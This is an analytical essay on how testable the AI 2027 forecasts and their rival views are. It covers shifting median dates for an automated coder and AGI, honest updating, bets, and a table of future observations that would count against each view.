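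Loose comparisons between the story and the news are weaker still. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the original timelines forecast but thought at the time that the scenario was farfetched. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds many parallels between the scenario and the events of the following year. For example, in the scenario's May 2027, the project sidelines or fires people who sympathize with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the US defense secretary labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. But that was a government ban on a whole company, which a judge then blocked, rather than a project removing individuals. If the comparison can be this loose, almost any dispute over AI safety could have counted as a match.

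In the scenario, a model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. This prediction could easily have been wrong, since models might have needed special training to hack. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is good evidence that the forecasters understand how AI abilities develop, but it doesn't test their economic forecasts.

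Errors in some forecasting models would also be hard to detect. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examines the models behind the April 2025 dates, one of which extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people strongly disagree about how much this trend will speed up, and that their estimates lead to vastly different dates.

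A modeler who assumes that AI progress accelerates enough has largely fixed the forecast date before looking at the data. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can do doubles in five months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 5 months, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, and even infinitely many add up to only 50 months. If the automated coder needs to handle tasks that take a person a year, it arrives in about 28 months if AI can now do one-day tasks, and in about 41 months if it can do only one-minute tasks. A 480-fold error about current ability therefore shifts the date by only 13 months, compared with almost four years if the doubling time were constant.

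### How the dates have moved

The forecasters' medians were later than the dates in the story and have changed several times. The table combines the history in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with the revisions in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (both AI Futures Project, 2026). AGI here means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to strong AGI, but an AGI in this sense need not be faster or cheaper than people.

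| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo: coding milestone | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: coding milestone | Lifland: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | 2028 | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | | End of 2029 | | 2033 |
| November 2025 | | 2030 | | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 (automated coder) | December 2030 | Early 2032 (automated coder) | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (automated coder) | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 (automated coder) | About mid-2033 |

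In August 2026 the forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again and felt somewhat more confident in them. The AI Futures Project had posted no newer timelines update on its blog by late November.

The change of milestone makes part of the delay hard to see. In April 2025, Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030. A year later, he expected an automated coder, a somewhat less demanding milestone, in mid-2030. His median for AGI, which he defined the same way both times, slipped by about two years.

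Several newspapers made the opposite mistake in January 2026, when they compared the forecasters' old most likely year, 2027, with their new median dates. This exaggerated how much later the forecasts had become. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

Kokotajlo expected AGI in about three years in April 2025, in almost five in January 2026, and in about three again in April 2026. A critic can fairly point out that the expected wait was no shorter after a year. The record looks better over a longer period. His median was 2029 in August 2021, 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, and back to about mid-2029 in April 2026. Because the median ended close to where it had started nearly five years earlier, the expected wait shrank from eight years to three. Lifland started from a median of 2060 in 2021, so most of his revisions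 have been toward earlier dates.

### When is moving a date honest?

Even an honest forecaster may have to move a date every year. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already arrived. The median is then always about three years away. After ten years without AGI, the forecaster can still say "three more years" without contradiction. But under the original forecast, ten years without AGI had only an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power), so that outcome counts against it. A forecast therefore has to be judged as it was first published, even if the forecaster has since published a new median.

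Slow progress can also make later forecasts harder to refute. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, reduce the uncertainty. However, if timelines came to look longer, the forecasters might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more distant years. That is sensible, but the resulting forecast would be vaguer and so harder to test.

Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, thought that scientists can reasonably keep a theory's central claims after a failed prediction and adjust the assumptions around them. He called a research program progressive if its revisions predict something new and some of it comes true, and degenerating if they only account for facts already known.

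By this standard the updates are mixed. In 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later because progress was slower than they expected, and Lifland corrected errors in the model and took account of METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. In April 2026 they moved the dates earlier because task lengths were growing faster. Both revisions responded to evidence, and the forecasters gave their reasons.

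One of the April changes deserves more suspicion. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he shortened the tasks he thinks an automated coder must be able to complete, from three years of human work to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling. He may be right, but the change adds no new prediction that could test it.

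On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guesses that his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo outside the model is a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads. Only seeing whether the automated coder arrives can settle a difference like that.

The August switch to coding uplift as the main signal added a risky prediction, because Kokotajlo's numbers fail if the uplift is still near 2 in early 2027. If that happens, accepting a much later date would be honest updating, but keeping the date and switching to another signal that happens to look better would protect the forecast from refutation.

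None of these revisions changes the claim that AI will automate AI research before it transforms the economy. A forecaster can always attribute a year with little change to slow progress and keep the same expected order. Testing that order requires watching whether AI takes over ordinary jobs or AI research first, regardless of when either happens.

### A condition and an admission

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecast dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. The new rule ends this confusion and separates the technical question of how fast AI could develop from the political question of whether it will be slowed down.

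It also gives the forecasters an excuse if their dates turn out wrong. They want governments to slow AI down, and if governments do, nobody will learn whether the dates were right. A slowdown would be a reasonable excuse if it came from a treaty or a legal limit on training, which everyone could see, but a poor one if companies ran short of money for chips, because Erdil predicts that shortage and it is part of the disagreement. The forecasters could remove most of the problem by publishing in advance a list of events that would void the forecast.

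Publishing an unconditional probability as well would remove the remaining protection from refutation. If the automated coder has a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 at full speed and a 10 percent chance after a serious slowdown, and such a slowdown has a 30 percent chance, the overall probability is 45 percent. Readers could test that figure whatever governments do. FutureSearch's median date for the superhuman coder, which it moved from 2032 to 2031 in April 2026, did allow for government friction, so it isn't directly comparable with the new conditional dates.

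In February 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that even by the end of the year it would probably be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The forecast therefore implies that takeoff might start soon, but that nobody will know until it is very close.

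In saying this, the forecasters conceded much of the critic's complaint, but they did so before the year's results were in. If results through the end of 2026 can't refute a takeoff in 2027, the forecasters can't cite a good year for revenue and coding agents as proof of one either.

Other short-timeline forecasts also make early claims that people can check, but their most important claims come later. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, lists AGI by 2027 and a government AGI project as open, and the intelligence explosion of 2027–29 as pending. Anthropic set an earlier deadline in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction precise enough to test and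 gave it a chance of about 6 percent. If the prediction fails, that will count against Anthropic's forecast but hardly against those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both expected AGI later.

Secrecy protects a forecast for less time than the critic suggests. FutureSearch is frightened of what AI companies might be doing without the public's knowledge, but a company with nothing to hide would look much the same from outside, so the lack of public information isn't evidence either way. In the scenario, the economy booms within about two years of the superhuman coder. If there had been no boom by 2032, anyone claiming that a company had secretly automated its research in 2028 would have to explain why.

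### The same standards for the other views

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI will spread about as gradually as electricity did, rules out more near-term outcomes than the short-timeline scenarios do. A sudden boom would be strong evidence against it, and Narayanan and Kapoor took that risk in April 2025, before the data were available. But a year of small economic effects can't count against their view, and its long-run claims are less definite. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* raises the concern that the view allows AI to develop gradually, over a few decades, into something very like AGI that can replace people in much of what they do. If so, the view rules out only a fast transformation, and its defenders should specify how fast a transformation would have to be to refute it.

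Skeptics often avoid dates and numbers. The economist Benjamin Jones, who has written about AI and growth with the Jones of the weak-links papers, argues that 30 percent growth would be unprecedented, because growth in the richest economies has sped up by only about three percentage points in all of history. He considers it "very unlikely" but declines to give a probability, so his forecast can be scored only if such growth arrives.

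*My AI Predictions for 2027* argued that timelines are longer than 2027. A reply defending the forecasters pointed out that they all agreed with this, and asked for the skeptic's own median date for the superhuman coder. That was a fair request. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* shows that a skeptic can commit to a date, and its forecast will be easy to grade once people agree on what counts as AGI.

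The broad-automation view makes the riskiest claim about order, because it would be wrong if companies fully automated research while most office jobs remained untouched. If AI did 95 percent of the work at an AI company and hardly any elsewhere, the view's defenders could still say that research wasn't "fully" automated, so they should choose a threshold now. Their dates are even harder to refute than those in *AI 2027*. In 2025, Erdil's median for the automation of remote work was about twenty years away, so he could still expect it in the 2040s after many years of little change. Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions about the period before superintelligence, but such predictions are just as necessary for testing their own view.

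### Bets

A bet requires both sides to agree on terms in advance. A commenter on a forum copy of *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The discussion of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* includes an offer to bet the same amount, with unemployment, economic growth, energy use or global catastrophes as suggested subjects. Neither offer sets a threshold, a date or odds, so neither can test the forecasts yet.

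The terms matter because a payout after takeoff may be worth little to the winner, who could be dead or living in such abundance that the money hardly matters. Suppose a forecaster gives takeoff by 2030 a 50 percent chance and expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much afterward. If the forecaster stakes $1,000 at even odds, the expected loss is $450. To break even, the forecaster needs the other side to put up $10,000. A skeptic who thinks takeoff has a 5 percent chance should still gladly accept those terms, so the two can bet. But refusing even odds doesn't show that the forecaster is insincere.

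The skeptic can also pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and a bank might charge less. The commenter who offered $10,000 answers that someone with short timelines should borrow from banks until another loan isn't worthwhile, then take the bet too. That works only if the bet is still attractive by then, for example because the banks have refused to lend any more.

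Forecasters also reveal their beliefs when they plan their own lives. In February 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50 percent.

Bets on jobs easily mix up what AI can do with what firms use it for. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 25 percent chance of being able to do most office work by the end of 2027, and a 25 percent chance that firms would then hand over half of that work within three years. If a skeptic offers 3 to 1 on mass unemployment among office workers by the end of 2030, those odds are fair for the first claim alone. But the bet pays only if both happen, which has a chance of about 6 percent, so fair odds would be 15 to 1.

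People with the research-first view have even less reason to bet on an early boom, and they should often take the skeptic's side of a bet on GDP in 2027. A better bet between the two sides would be on how much AI speeds up coding, or on how much of an AI company's research still needs people, because it would pay out while money is still useful.

### What would count against each view

The table gives dates by which evidence could count against each view. The numbers are illustrative where no forecaster has published a threshold. A treaty or law that seriously slowed AI would void the first, fifth and sixth rows.

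| Date | Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Coding uplift at the leading AI company is still about 2 | Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder, strongly |
| End of 2027 | AI revenue has kept growing about sixfold a year, but AI adds less than half a point to productivity growth | The use of revenue as evidence for short timelines |
| Any time before automated AI research | AI displaces a large share of office workers and US growth stays above 5 percent for two years | The research-first order, strongly; *AI as Normal Technology*, strongly |
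| Any time | Outside inspectors confirm that AI does at least 95 percent of a leading company's research, while few office workers elsewhere have lost their jobs to AI | The broad-automation order, strongly |
| January 2030 | No automated coder | Short timelines, moderately (Halstead gives this a 40 percent chance) |
| January 2035 | Still no automated coder | The AI Futures Project's dates, more strongly (20 percent) |
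| Three years after confirmed automated AI research | AI still adds less than one point a year to growth | A fast economic transformation after research is automated |
| Three years after confirmed automated AI research | The US economy is growing more than 10 percent a year | *AI as Normal Technology*, strongly |
| 2045 | People still do most remote work | Erdil's date for full automation, weakly, since his median implies about even odds |
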